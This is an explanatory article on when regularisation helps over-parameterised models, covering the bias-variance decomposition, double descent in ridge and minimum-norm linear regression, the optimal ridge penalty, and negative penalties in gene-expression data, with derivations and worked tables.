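# When regularisation stops helping over-parameterised models

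## What bias, variance and regularisation mean

Regularisation means constraining a machine-learning model so that it follows its training data less closely, in the hope that it will predict new data better. Examples include shrinking an estimate towards zero and stopping a neural network's training before it has fitted every example. The standard justification is the bias-variance trade-off. A very flexible model picks up chance patterns in its training data, and a constraint suppresses them but introduces some distortion. This justification has looked incomplete since the late 2010s, because researchers have trained models with far more adjustable parameters than data points, let them fit the data exactly, and found that they predict well with little or no added constraint.

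The usual setting is supervised learning, where the training data consist of n examples, each pairing an input x with an output y, such as a photograph with its label or a patient's measurements with a later diagnosis. A learner, meaning a type of model together with a training procedure, turns these examples into a predictor g. The training error of g is its average error on these examples, and its test error is its average error on new examples from the same source. A learner is flexible if it can fit many different patterns, including noise. For example, a polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points with different inputs, whereas a straight line cannot follow a zigzag.

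### Splitting the error

The input rarely fixes the output completely. Write y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the average output for input x and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Any relation can take this form, as lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University point out, since ε is simply whatever f(x) leaves over. Now imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and training a fresh predictor on each. Let m(x) be the average of all their predictions at x. The error on a new example then splits into three pieces:

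y − g(x) = ε + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − g(x)]

Square both sides and average over training sets and over the new example's noise. The new noise has mean zero and no connection with the training set, so its products with the other pieces average to zero. The middle piece is a fixed number, and the last averages to zero by the definition of m(x), so their product vanishes as well. Only the squares survive:

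E[(y − g(x))²] = σ² + (m(x) − f(x))² + E[(g(x) − m(x))²]

The terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging a learner's predictions over many possible training sets. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one training set to another. No predictor's test error can fall below σ², the noise floor. The test error above that floor, squared bias plus variance, is called the excess risk. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021), a survey of over-parameterised learning, begins with this formula averaged over all inputs.

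The formula holds for squared error, but the share of misclassified images, for example, doesn't split into such a clean sum. The formula is also only an identity, and Neal (2019) stresses in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* that it doesn't force one term to rise when the other falls. Showing that bias and variance do trade off requires evidence for each kind of learner.

### Shrinking an average

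In one simple case the trade-off certainly exists. Suppose the true mean of some quantity is 1, each observation carries noise of variance 4, and the task is to estimate the mean from n observations. The plain average has no bias and a variance of 4/n. Multiply it by a factor c between 0 and 1, and the estimate centres on c instead of 1, so the squared bias becomes (1 − c)² while the variance drops to 4c²/n:

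error(c) = (1 − c)² + 4c²/n

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best factor, c = n/(n + 4), and an error of 4/(n + 4).

| n | Error of plain average | Best c | Squared bias | Variance | Error at best c | Error if c stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.0083 | 0.0826 | 0.0909 | 0.275 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.0099 | 0.2525 |

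With four observations, the best shrinkage halves the error. With 400, it reduces the error by only one per cent, and if the estimate is used to predict a new observation, whose own noise adds 4, the error falls only from 4.01 to 4.0099. The last column shows that keeping the shrinkage that was ideal for four observations makes the error at 400 about 25 times that of the plain average. This happens because the formula divides the variance by n but not the bias. More data therefore leaves less variance for shrinkage to remove, while the bias from a given amount of shrinkage stays the same.

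The effect of a penalty also depends on whether it is added to the sum or the average of the squared errors. A ridge penalty adds λ times the squared estimate to the sum, which gives c = n/(n + λ). λ = 4 is then best at every n, and with λ fixed, the penalty shrinks the estimate less as n grows. Neural-network software commonly adds the penalty to the average instead, in which case c stays the same as n grows.

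The example makes shrinkage look easier than it is, because the best c depends on the true mean, which the statistician is trying to estimate. If the true mean were 3, halving the average of four observations would raise the error from 1 to 2.5. In practice, people choose the strength of a constraint from the data, most often by cross-validation, which trains the model on some of the examples and tests its predictions on the rest.

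### The classical account

In the classical account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as models become more flexible. Rigid models underfit because they miss real structure, and bias dominates their error. Very flexible models overfit by reproducing noise, and variance dominates. The best model sits at the bottom of the U, and regularisation is a way of getting there from the flexible side. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) quotes a corollary from a standard statistics textbook, that a model with no errors on its training data has overfitted and should be expected to do badly on new data. Universities still teach this account. In *Generalization*, a set of Boston University course slides, Gardos (2026) fits polynomials of rising order to a few points; the training error falls to zero, while the test error is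 lowest for a cubic.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) gave the classic statement for neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*: "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". They support this partly by considering a predictor that passes through every noisy training point. At a training input, its prediction is the observed y, which averages out to f(x) over training sets, so the bias there is zero. But the variance is σ², the full variance of the noise. The expected error on a new observation at that input is therefore 2σ², twice the minimum possible, and more data at other inputs does not lower it.

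That argument holds at the training inputs. But a new input rarely coincides with one of them, and between them the prediction depends on which of the many exact fits the learner produces. Most of the later surprises come from this dependence.

Geman and colleagues also ran experiments on a task with two input variables and 100 training examples, in which a sinusoidal boundary separated two classes. The best network had 15 hidden units (the internal units between input and output) when the boundary was sharp, but only one when they blurred it at random. More noise favoured the more constrained learner, as the theory predicts. Their nearest-neighbour predictors, which average the outputs of the k closest training examples, also did best with more constraint when there was more noise, using two or three neighbours for the sharp boundary and eight or nine for the blurred one.

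Their results on handwritten digits were less tidy. They took 1,200 digits from 12 people, flipped each pixel with probability 0.2 to make the task harder, and trained networks on repeated samples of 200. With four hidden units, the test error reached its minimum after about 100 training steps and then rose, although the fit to the training data kept improving. When they varied the number of hidden units up to 24, bias fell as expected, but variance rose and then dipped in the largest networks. Geman and colleagues attributed the dip to convergence problems and to stopping training early, and they kept their general claim.

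Neal re-examined these plots and found that variance fell over roughly the last two-thirds of the digit curve. In Neal's own experiments on image data, bias and variance both fell as networks widened. Neal seems right that the 1992 network data never clearly showed the trade-off. Those data could not have settled whether networks follow it, because the experimenters had picked the training length with the lowest test error for each network size. Every point on the curve was therefore a regularised network, and the experiments did not show how the large ones would have performed if trained to an exact fit.

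### Ways to regularise

Jeong and Han's lecture slides, *Regularization*, quote a common definition of regularisation from a 2016 textbook as a change to a learning algorithm "intended to reduce its generalization error, but not its training error". This is a little narrow, since some learning algorithms tend towards simple solutions without anyone intending it. A broader definition covers anything that steers an algorithm away from the closest possible fit to its training data, or towards simpler solutions among those that fit equally well.

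Penalties are the oldest form of regularisation. A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients to the training loss. Weight decay, used in neural networks, shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, and under plain gradient descent the two are equivalent. Early stopping limits how far the model can move from its starting point during training. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as a mirrored photograph with the same label. A hard constraint is built into the model's structure, so training cannot undo it. For example, a network might apply the same weights at every position in an image.

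Sheppert (2026), in *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning*, a review of about 95 studies, relates several of these methods to the decomposition. Penalties and early stopping cut variance by limiting the model's effective complexity, while augmentation acts like a larger sample. An engineer can weaken a penalty as data accumulate, but a hard constraint based on a false structural assumption leaves a bias that no amount of data removes. If the assumption is true, the constraint lowers variance without adding bias. Geman and colleagues thought such constraints were the main route to solving hard perceptual tasks, and concluded that designers would have to build the right biases into the architecture.

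All of these are explicit regularisation if that means a constraint someone added on purpose. Implicit regularisation is a preference for simple solutions that comes from the training algorithm or the data, with no penalty added. Suppose a model has two coefficients, a and b, and fits its only training example exactly when a + b = 2. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, including (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1). Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters step by step to reduce the error, moves a and b by equal amounts here because both affect the error in the same way. Starting from (0, 0), the only exact fit it can reach is (1, 1). This is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. Its sum is 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0) and 34 for (5, −3). Gradient descent starting from zero also leads to the minimum-norm solution in least-squares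 regression generally.

Papers define "explicit" and "implicit" regularisation differently. *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) reserves "explicit" for techniques that do not depend on the data, such as weight decay and dropout. It therefore counts augmentation as implicit, although earlier work had counted it as explicit. Belkin and colleagues call the choice of architecture explicit and early stopping implicit. Classified by purpose, augmentation and early stopping are both explicit.

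### Two meanings of a large sample

A large sample can mean many examples or many examples per parameter. The two were the same for the shrunken average, which had one parameter, but they can differ for other models. A million photographs is a lot of data but a small sample for a network with a billion weights. Dar and colleagues say that deep learning ordinarily uses training sets that are large in themselves but quite small relative to the number of parameters.

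A model is over-parameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Fitting the data exactly, including the noise, is called interpolation, and the interpolation threshold is the model size or sample size at which the model can only just do this. As a rough rule, Belkin and colleagues put the threshold where the number of parameters is about the number of training examples times the number of outputs. ImageNet has roughly a million labelled photographs in a thousand classes, so its threshold is about a billion parameters, more than many networks built for it have. By the same rule, one of those networks would be far past the threshold if it were trained on only a few thousand photographs, so whether a model is over-parameterised depends on the data set as well as the model.

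In the 1992 digit experiment, 200 examples with ten outputs each make 2,000 values to fit. A network with 256 pixel inputs and 24 hidden units has 6,418 weights, counting the constant input to each unit. The rule puts the threshold at about eight hidden units, so by this count much of the region where variance dipped was already over-parameterised.

A model with many parameters does not necessarily interpolate its training data. Language models are very large, but developers often pretrain them with only one or a few passes over the text, and the models may not come close to zero error on it. Dar and colleagues leave them out of the standard case for that reason. Sheppert distinguishes nominal capacity, the number of parameters, from effective capacity, the range of functions that training explores. Implicit regularisation can make effective capacity far smaller than nominal capacity, which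 leaves less variance for an explicit penalty to remove.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that past the threshold, where every candidate network reaches zero training error, a more expressive network often makes fewer mistakes on new data. The classical picture would leave regularisation as the only source of improvement there. The best-known form of this behaviour is double descent, in which test error peaks near the threshold and falls again as the model grows. Neither double descent nor the shrunken average settles whether a particular constraint is worth adding. In a linear regression, an image classifier or a language model, whether one more constraint lowers the error, leaves it unchanged or raises it depends on the number of examples, the size of the model, the noise in the data and the chosen measure of success.

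## Linear regression with 500 features as the sample grows

Linear regression shows double descent and is simple enough that the effect of a penalty can be calculated exactly. A linear model predicts y as a weighted sum of d input features, and training chooses the d weights, or coefficients. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) uses a case with d = 500. Each feature is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The output is the true weighted sum plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.5, so the noise variance σ² is 0.25. The true coefficients, β, have a sum of squares ‖β‖² equal to 1. The number of features stays fixed while the number of training examples, n, grows.

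Because the features are independent and have equal variance, the excess risk of an estimate b is ‖b − β‖², the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients. Setting every coefficient to zero gives an excess risk of 1, so a method that scores above 1 does worse than ignoring the inputs. Even with β known exactly, the test error would be 0.25.

### The ridge estimator and its best penalty

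Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row per example, and y the list of outputs. Ordinary least squares picks the b that minimises ‖y − Xb‖², the sum of squared training errors. Ridge regression minimises

‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

and its solution is b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. The same solution comes from adding 500 made-up examples to the data and running ordinary least squares. Each made-up example has one feature equal to √λ, all the others equal to 0, and an output of 0.

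Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, proposed the method for features that overlap so much that least squares gives unstable coefficients. They proved that some positive λ always gives a smaller mean squared error than least squares. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) points out that this is consistent with the Gauss–Markov theorem, under which least squares has the lowest variance of any linear unbiased estimator, because ridge is biased and a small bias can bring a larger reduction in variance.

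To see why a small penalty must help, split the problem into directions. For any X there are d perpendicular directions in the space of coefficients along which the regression falls apart into d separate one-dimensional problems. Let s² be the amount of data along one of these directions, meaning the sum, over all examples, of the squared length of the input in that direction. If β has component β₁ there, ridge estimates that component as

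[s²/(s² + λ)] β₁ + [s/(s² + λ)] × (noise of variance σ²)

This is the shrunken average of the previous section, with s² in place of the number of observations. Its expected squared error is

λ²β₁²/(s² + λ)² + σ²s²/(s² + λ)²

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance, both for a fixed set of inputs. When λ is close to zero, the squared bias grows in proportion to λ², while the variance falls by an amount proportional to λ. A small enough penalty therefore always reduces the total error, provided that there is some noise and some data along the direction. Hoerl and Kennard's theorem doesn't give a threshold for the penalty, because the threshold depends on the unknown β.

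In the 500-feature setting it is possible to say. The inputs have no preferred direction, so the squared component of β along any of the d directions averages ‖β‖²/d, which is 0.002. Putting this in for β₁² and adding up the directions gives the expected excess risk. The slope of each term with respect to λ is

2s²(λ‖β‖²/d − σ²)/(s² + λ)³

This is negative when λ is small, positive when λ is large, and zero at λ = dσ²/‖β‖², or 500 × 0.25 / 1 = 125. That value is the noise variance divided by the average squared coefficient, 0.25/0.002, and is the same for every direction, whatever its s².

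The best ridge penalty, λ = 125, is the same for every n. It adds as much made-up data along each direction as 125 typical examples would, so its influence fades as real examples accumulate. The penalty's weight per example, λ/n, is 2.5 at n = 50, 0.25 at n = 500 and 0.0025 at n = 50,000.

### Gradient descent without a penalty

With fewer than 500 examples, infinitely many coefficient lists fit the training data exactly, and the error depends on which one the learner returns. Gradient descent repeats the step

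b ← b + tXᵀ(y − Xb)

where t is a small step size. The quantity it adds, Xᵀ(y − Xb), is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If b starts at zero, it therefore remains a weighted sum of training inputs for as long as training lasts. Now take any other exact fit and call the difference between the two u. Both fits give the same predictions on the training inputs, so u is perpendicular to every one of them, and hence to b itself. By Pythagoras, the other fit has a squared length of ‖b‖² + ‖u‖², which is larger. Gradient descent thus ends at the minimum-norm solution. In the two-coefficient example of the previous section, the only training input was (1, 1), and the other exact fits differed from it by multiples of (1, −1).

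Ridge regression reaches the same solution when λ shrinks to zero. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, call the method "ridgeless" for that reason, and they worked out its error when n and the number of features are both large. Write γ for the number of features per example, d/n. The excess risk approaches

‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1

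σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1

The first term of the upper formula is the error that would remain without noise. In that case, the minimum-norm solution would be the part of β that lies in the span of the n training inputs. A random n-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space captures on average a fraction n/d of the squared length of β, which leaves a fraction 1 − n/d, or 1 − 1/γ. This term shrinks steadily as n grows.

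The other term is the error from fitting noise, which grows sharply as n approaches d. Adding a single example shows why. Let p be the part of the new input that is perpendicular to all n earlier ones, and let r be the error that the old fit makes on the new example. To fit the new example exactly without disturbing the others, the minimum-norm solution must move a distance |r|/‖p‖ along p. The squared length of p averages d − n. After 50 examples that is 450, so the new example barely changes the coefficients. After 499 examples it averages only 1, and in about 8 per cent of samples ‖p‖ is below 0.1. An error of 0.5, which is ordinary noise here, then shifts the coefficients by at least 5, although the true coefficient vector has length 1. At n = 500 the average squared shift is infinite, because the average of 1/z² is infinite for a normal variable z with mean 0.

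*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) explains the same effect by the number of exact fits available. When n is far below d, there are many exact fits, some with small norms. At n = d only one remains, and it needs a large norm to fit the noise. Beyond n = d an exact fit is generally impossible, so least squares starts to average out the noise and the variance falls.

Nakkiran ran simulations with 1,000 features and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 50 trials at each sample size, and the results agreed closely with the formulas. As the sample grew, the test error fell, rose to a peak at n = 1,000 and fell again. This pattern, in which more data make the same model worse over some range of sample sizes, is called sample-wise double descent.

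The two papers divide the error into bias and variance differently. Hastie and colleagues hold the inputs fixed, while Nakkiran averages over them too, which is closer to the usual definition of bias, and gets a squared bias of (1 − n/d)²‖β‖². The rest of the first term then counts as variance, since it depends on which directions the sample covers. At n = 250 in the 500-feature setting, squared bias and variance are 0.5 and 0.25 by Hastie and colleagues' method and 0.25 and 0.5 by Nakkiran's, with a total of 0.75 in both.

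### The error at each sample size

With a penalty, the formula from Hastie and colleagues is longer, but it simplifies at the best λ. The table shows its values for 500 features. The formula is a large-dimension approximation, but 500 features is enough for it to be close. At n = 1,000 without a penalty, for example, the exact expected excess risk is 0.2505 and the formula gives 0.2500.

| n | Features per example | Bias, no penalty (inputs fixed) | Variance, no penalty | Excess risk, no penalty | Excess risk, λ = 125 | Reduction |
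|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.900 | 0.028 | 0.928 | 0.921 | 0.7% |
| 250 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.640 | 15% |
| 375 | 1.33 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 500 | 1 | 0 | unbounded | unbounded | 0.390 | – |
| 625 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.309 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.175 | 30% |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0278 | 0.0278 | 0.0269 | 3% |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.002525 | 0.002525 | 0.002519 | 0.25% |

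Without a penalty, the error falls until n = 250 and then rises. Between 375 and 625 examples, the fitted model is worse than one that always predicts zero. The error doesn't return to its value at n = 250 until there are about 667 examples, more than two and a half times as many.

The low point depends on the noise. Rearranging Hastie and colleagues' formula puts it at n = d(1 − σ/‖β‖). For Nakkiran's cleaner data, that is 900 examples, much nearer the threshold of 1,000. If the noise is as strong as the signal, the low point disappears, and the minimum-norm fit does worse than predicting zero at every n below d.

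The penalty matters most near the threshold and little at either extreme. At n = 50, the training inputs span only 50 of the 500 directions. Both ridge and gradient descent estimate zero along the other 450, which accounts for 0.900 of the error whatever λ is. The penalty can only reduce the noise that the fit has picked up, and there is little of it. At n = 50,000, there are enough data along every direction for least squares to average out nearly all the noise. The penalty still helps, as Hoerl and Kennard's theorem requires, but it reduces a total test error of 0.2525 by only 0.000006. Near the threshold, the model has just enough data to fit all the directions but too little to fit them all well, and λ = 125 shrinks the estimates along the poorly measured directions while barely changing the others.

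*Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (Klishin, Kutz and Manohar, 2026) reports a similar peak in reconstructions of 1,727 weekly maps of sea-surface temperature. Each map was reconstructed from a few sensors as a combination of 100 standard patterns. The sensors correspond to examples and the 100 pattern strengths to coefficients. With least squares, the error spiked at about 100 sensors in most of the set-ups that had any noise, and earlier in some. A ridge-type penalty removed the spike in every set-up. Even without instrument noise, temperature variation that the 100 patterns could not express could produce the spike. Hastie and colleagues prove that, in regression too, if the output depends on further independent features that the model leaves out, their contribution acts like additional noise.

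### Why more data cannot hurt at the best penalty

In the last-but-one column of the table the error falls at every step. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that this always happens in their setting, for any β, any noise level and any n and d, however small. The proof is short. At λ = dσ²/‖β‖², the bias and variance terms combine, and the expected excess risk becomes the average of

Σ σ²/(s² + λ)

where the sum runs over the d directions. Now draw n + 1 examples and delete the last. What remains is a fair sample of size n, so it is enough to compare the two data sets. An extra example can add to the amount of data along a direction but cannot take any away. A theorem about matrices, Cauchy interlacing, turns this into a statement about the ranked values of s²: the largest is at least as large as before, so is the next largest, and so on down the list. Every term in the sum therefore stays the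 same or falls.

The argument relies on the best λ being the same for n and n + 1 examples, and on the bias and variance terms merging into one expression that can only fall as s² rises. The minimum-norm solution's error peaks because a direction with no data adds ‖β‖²/d to the error, while a direction with a tiny amount of data adds σ²/s², which can be enormous.

The penalty doesn't need to be exactly right. The algebra in their proof shows that any fixed λ of at least 62.5, half the best value, removes the double descent, because the error then never rises with n. A similar calculation shows that any λ up to 250, twice the best value, beats the unpenalised minimum-norm fit at every sample size. Any λ between 62.5 and 250 therefore does both. At n = 500, where the choice matters most, λ = 62.5 gives an excess risk of 0.419 and λ = 250 gives 0.417, compared with 0.390 at the optimum. This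 doesn't hold for penalties that are far too weak. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, show that badly tuned ridge regression generally does not improve steadily as data accumulate, even when all features have equal variance.

Nakkiran and colleagues also found a case in which ridge regression gets worse with more data, even with the best regularisation strength λ. With probability 0.98, an example has only the first of two features, and its output is exactly 1. With probability 0.02, it has only the second feature, and its output is +20 or −20 at random. The true coefficients are 1 and 0, so a linear model is correct on average, but all the noise is in examples with the second feature. With one training example, the best λ is about 0.167 and the expected test error is just under 8.157. With two examples, the best λ is about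 0.643 and the expected test error is just over 8.179.

Noise that no predictor could avoid contributes 8 to each of those totals, so the excess risk rises from about 0.157 to 0.179, or 14 per cent. A single example already reveals the first coefficient 98 per cent of the time. A second example adds little information about that coefficient, but it roughly doubles the chance that the training set contains a value of ±20, from 2 to 4 per cent. Ridge uses one λ for both coefficients, and a penalty strong enough to control the estimate of the second also worsens the estimate of the first. Although the loss is small and the example is artificial, it shows that the guarantee depends on noise being equally strong everywhere.

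Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that the error never rises as the sample grows when features have unequal variances. Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, later proved this for the large-dimension limit under mild conditions. With unequal variances, the best λ need not be the same at every n, and it can even be zero or negative.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved a companion result for model size. Suppose that the sample is fixed and the model sees only a random d-dimensional projection of a longer list of equally important features. With the best penalty for each d, enlarging the model never hurts. This result depends on the features being equally important. Hastie and colleagues studied a case in which each added feature carries less signal than the ones before it. With the best penalty, the error had no peak at the threshold and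 was lowest near it, but it rose again for much larger models. A single penalty applied equally to all features is a poor match for features that differ so much in value.

Some of this also holds for less tidy problems. Nakkiran and colleagues passed small pictures of clothing from the ten-class Fashion-MNIST data set through 500 fixed random units, then trained a classifier on the outputs with ridge regression. The test error peaked as the sample grew when the penalty was too small, but fell steadily with the best penalty. The best λ was again roughly the same at all sample sizes. They also trained five-layer convolutional networks of various widths on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. With the best weight decay for each width, the test error fell almost steadily as the networks widened, but no single value was best for all of them. These are experiments on a few data sets,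 and nobody has a proof of this kind for neural networks.

### A penalty that grows with the sample

As with the shrunken average, the influence of a fixed λ fades as n grows only if the penalty is added to the sum of squared errors. Hastie and colleagues add it to the average squared error, where the best strength is σ²γ/‖β‖², which is 125/n here and so falls as data accumulate. Keeping that strength constant is equivalent to adding the penalty to the sum and raising λ in proportion to n.

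Suppose an engineer tunes the penalty at n = 500, finds that the best strength is 0.25 per example, and keeps it there as the sample grows. At n = 1,000 the penalty is twice as strong as it should be, and the excess risk is 0.194, which is worse than the 0.175 of the best penalty but better than the 0.250 of no penalty. At n = 5,000 the excess risk is 0.065, more than twice what the model would achieve with no penalty. At n = 50,000 it is 0.042, compared with 0.0025 with no penalty.

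With many examples, the amount of data along each direction, s², is close to n. Ridge then multiplies the least-squares estimate by a shrinkage factor of n/(n + 0.25n), which is 0.8 however large n becomes. As n grows, the variance goes to zero but every coefficient stays a fifth too small, so the excess risk settles at 0.2², or 0.04. For a general ridge strength of α per example, it settles at (α/(1 + α))²‖β‖².

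In this setting, regularisation starts to hurt at large n only if the penalty grows with the sample or was too strong to begin with. A constant λ of any size eventually becomes harmless, because the bias it causes shrinks in proportion to 1/n², faster than the variance. The values in the λ = 125 column converge to those in the no-penalty column without crossing them.

### Choosing λ when the truth is unknown

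The formula dσ²/‖β‖² depends on the noise variance and the size of the true coefficients, and in practice neither is known, so practitioners usually choose λ by cross-validation. Leave-one-out, the most thorough form, fits the model on all examples but one, predicts the output of the omitted example, and repeats this for every example.

Refitting the model n times would be slow, but the leave-one-out errors for ridge regression can be computed from a single fit. The leave-one-out error on an example is its training error divided by 1 − h, where h is the weight of that example's own output in the model's prediction for it. When the model fits the data exactly, the formula gives 0/0, because the training error is 0 and h is 1. Hastie and colleagues derived an equivalent formula that still works in this case, so cross-validation can also be used to evaluate the minimum-norm solution, for which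 the training error is uninformative.

They also proved that, with equal-variance features and true coefficients that have no preferred direction, choosing λ by leave-one-out reaches the same limiting error as the best λ. Not knowing σ² and ‖β‖² therefore doesn't increase the error in the large-sample limit, though the choice of λ will be less reliable in small samples. The simplest kind of validation tunes λ on part of the data and then refits on all of it. If the penalty is added to the sum of squared errors, the chosen λ can be used unchanged in the refit, at least in the 500-feature setting, but if it is added to the average, λ needs rescaling.

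Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, propose a method that avoids the search. They look for the λ that minimises the expected error on new outputs at the same training inputs, and they show that it must satisfy

λ = σ² / (weighted average of the squared components of β)

The average runs over the directions described above, each weighted by s⁴/(s² + λ)³, so the weights depend on λ. If all the squared components equal ‖β‖²/d, the weights make no difference and the formula gives dσ²/‖β‖² again. Otherwise one can start from a guess, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat until λ stops changing. They prove that this converges to the best λ when the noise is small enough. In their simulations it also worked at larger noise levels, though it occasionally settled on a λ that was only locally best, which had a negligible effect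 on the error.

The procedure still requires σ² and β, which Timmermans and Alvarez estimate from the data. They take the coefficients β from a preliminary ridge fit with λ = 1. When there are more examples than features, they estimate the noise level σ² from the training errors of that fit, correcting for the noise that the model has fitted. When there are more features than examples, the training errors are too small to be informative, so they use two-fold cross-validation instead. Estimating both quantities adds one or two ridge fits.

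In one test on synthetic data with features of unequal variance, there were 450 features, 500 examples, a noise variance of 1 and true coefficients of length 1. The best possible λ gave a median test error of about 1.17, of which 1 is noise, and the method gave 1.23. The default in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, is λ = 1, which gave about 2.5. In the 500-feature setting, λ = 1 would leave an excess risk of about 2.7 at n = 500, so such a default can be nearly as bad as no penalty when the sample is close to the threshold.

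They also tried plugging estimates into the simple formula dσ²/‖β‖², which did worse than their method, with a test error of about 1.55. The formula itself was right, since with the true values it gives λ = 450, which matches the best λ in their tests. But the preliminary fit, with 450 features and 500 examples, was so close to the threshold that its coefficients had a length of 5.4 instead of 1, and the formula then produced a λ of about 20. With only 20 examples, the plug-in formula did slightly better than their method.

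The fixed-point method set λ to about 148, a third of the best value, which still brought the error close to the minimum. Its advantage over the other two shortcuts grew with the sample size and the noise. Timmermans and Alvarez did not test ordinary cross-validation, so their results do not show how much accuracy, if any, one loses by skipping the search.

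## Gene-expression data where the best penalty is zero or negative

In the regression with 500 features, the best ridge penalty was positive at every sample size, but all the features had the same variance, which real measurements seldom do. Gene-expression data record how active each gene is in a tissue sample. Many genes rise and fall together, so a few shared patterns account for much of the variation and thousands of weaker ones account for the rest. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, found that ridge regression on such data can predict best with almost no penalty, and showed in simulations that the best penalty can be negative.

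### Predicting liver chemistry from 3,116 genes

Kobak and colleagues' main data set covers 64 rats, with the expression levels of 3,116 genes in liver tissue and 10 clinical chemistry measurements for each rat. They rescaled every variable and ran a separate ridge regression to predict each clinical measurement from the gene expression levels. They scored each penalty λ by ten-fold cross-validation, testing on each tenth of the rats in turn after fitting the model to the other 57 or 58.

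With 50 randomly chosen genes, fewer than the number of rats, the error curve had its usual shape, with a clear minimum at a positive λ and a steep rise as λ approached zero. The curves looked similar with 75 genes. With all 3,116 genes, the steep rise disappeared. For five of the ten outcomes, the error was lowest at the smallest λ tested. For four others, the minimum lay at a moderate λ, but the error near zero was almost as low. Ridge regression approaches the minimum-norm solution as λ shrinks to zero, so an exact fit to a few dozen noisy measurements predicted about as well as any penalised fit. The same effect appeared in several other genomics data sets.

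Cross-validation on 64 rats is too imprecise to distinguish a best penalty of exactly zero from a small positive one, and the search covered only positive values. The gene data therefore show only that a penalty can be useless or slightly harmful, and the evidence for negative penalties comes from theory, simulations and image data. These results do not contradict Hoerl and Kennard's theorem that some positive penalty always beats least squares, because their proof assumes at least as many examples as features.

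### How weak features act as a penalty

Suppose a model has one useful feature with coefficient b and thousands of weak features unrelated to the output. Let S be the sum of the weak features' variances. An exact fit reproduces every training output, so the weak features must make up whatever error the useful feature leaves on each example.

They can do this easily. With thousands of weak features, each example has its own pattern of weak values, and the patterns of different examples are nearly perpendicular. The squared length of each pattern is close to S. To absorb an error r on one example without disturbing the others, the weak coefficients need a sum of squares of about r²/S. The sum of squares of all the coefficients is then

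b² + (sum of r² over the examples)/S

The minimum-norm solution makes this as small as possible. Multiplying by S doesn't change which b is best, and gives

(sum of r² over the examples) + S b²

This is the ridge objective for the useful feature alone, with λ = S. An exact fit with no penalty therefore gives the useful feature the same coefficient as a ridge penalty of S would. Kobak and colleagues proved this for any number of useful features, in the limit where the number of weak features goes to infinity and their total variance stays fixed. The predictions also converge to those of ridge regression.

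An explicit penalty adds to S. According to *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024), when the useful features have equal variance, the best explicit penalty is the best total penalty minus what the noise features already supply. In the 500-feature setting, the best total was 125. If weak features supplied 125, the best explicit penalty would be zero, and if they supplied 200, it would be −75.

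An invented example shows the size of the effect. There are 10 training examples and one useful feature with variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1. The noise variance is 4. With this feature alone, the best penalty is the noise variance divided by the squared coefficient, which is 4. Adding 10,000 weak features with variance 0.001 each gives S = 10.

| Explicit penalty | Total penalty on the useful feature | Error from the useful feature | Error from the weak features | Excess risk |
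|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 20 | 0.489 | 0.001 | 0.490 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.350 | 0.004 | 0.354 |
| −5 | 5 | 0.289 | 0.015 | 0.304 |
| −6 | 4 | 0.286 | 0.023 | 0.309 |
| −8 | 2 | 0.306 | 0.091 | 0.397 |

Least squares on the useful feature alone would have an excess risk of 0.400, so adding 10,000 useless features and fitting the data exactly improves the predictions. But the implicit penalty of 10 is larger than the best penalty for the useful feature, so adding any further penalty increases the error, and adding a negative one reduces it.

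The subtraction rule suggests −6, but the best value is about −5 because a negative penalty also enlarges the weak features' coefficients, which are fitted to noise and add random error to new predictions. Near −10, the explicit penalty would cancel the implicit one completely and the coefficients would grow without bound. In general, a negative λ is safe only while s² + λ stays positive for every direction that the training examples span, where s² measures how much the data vary along that direction.

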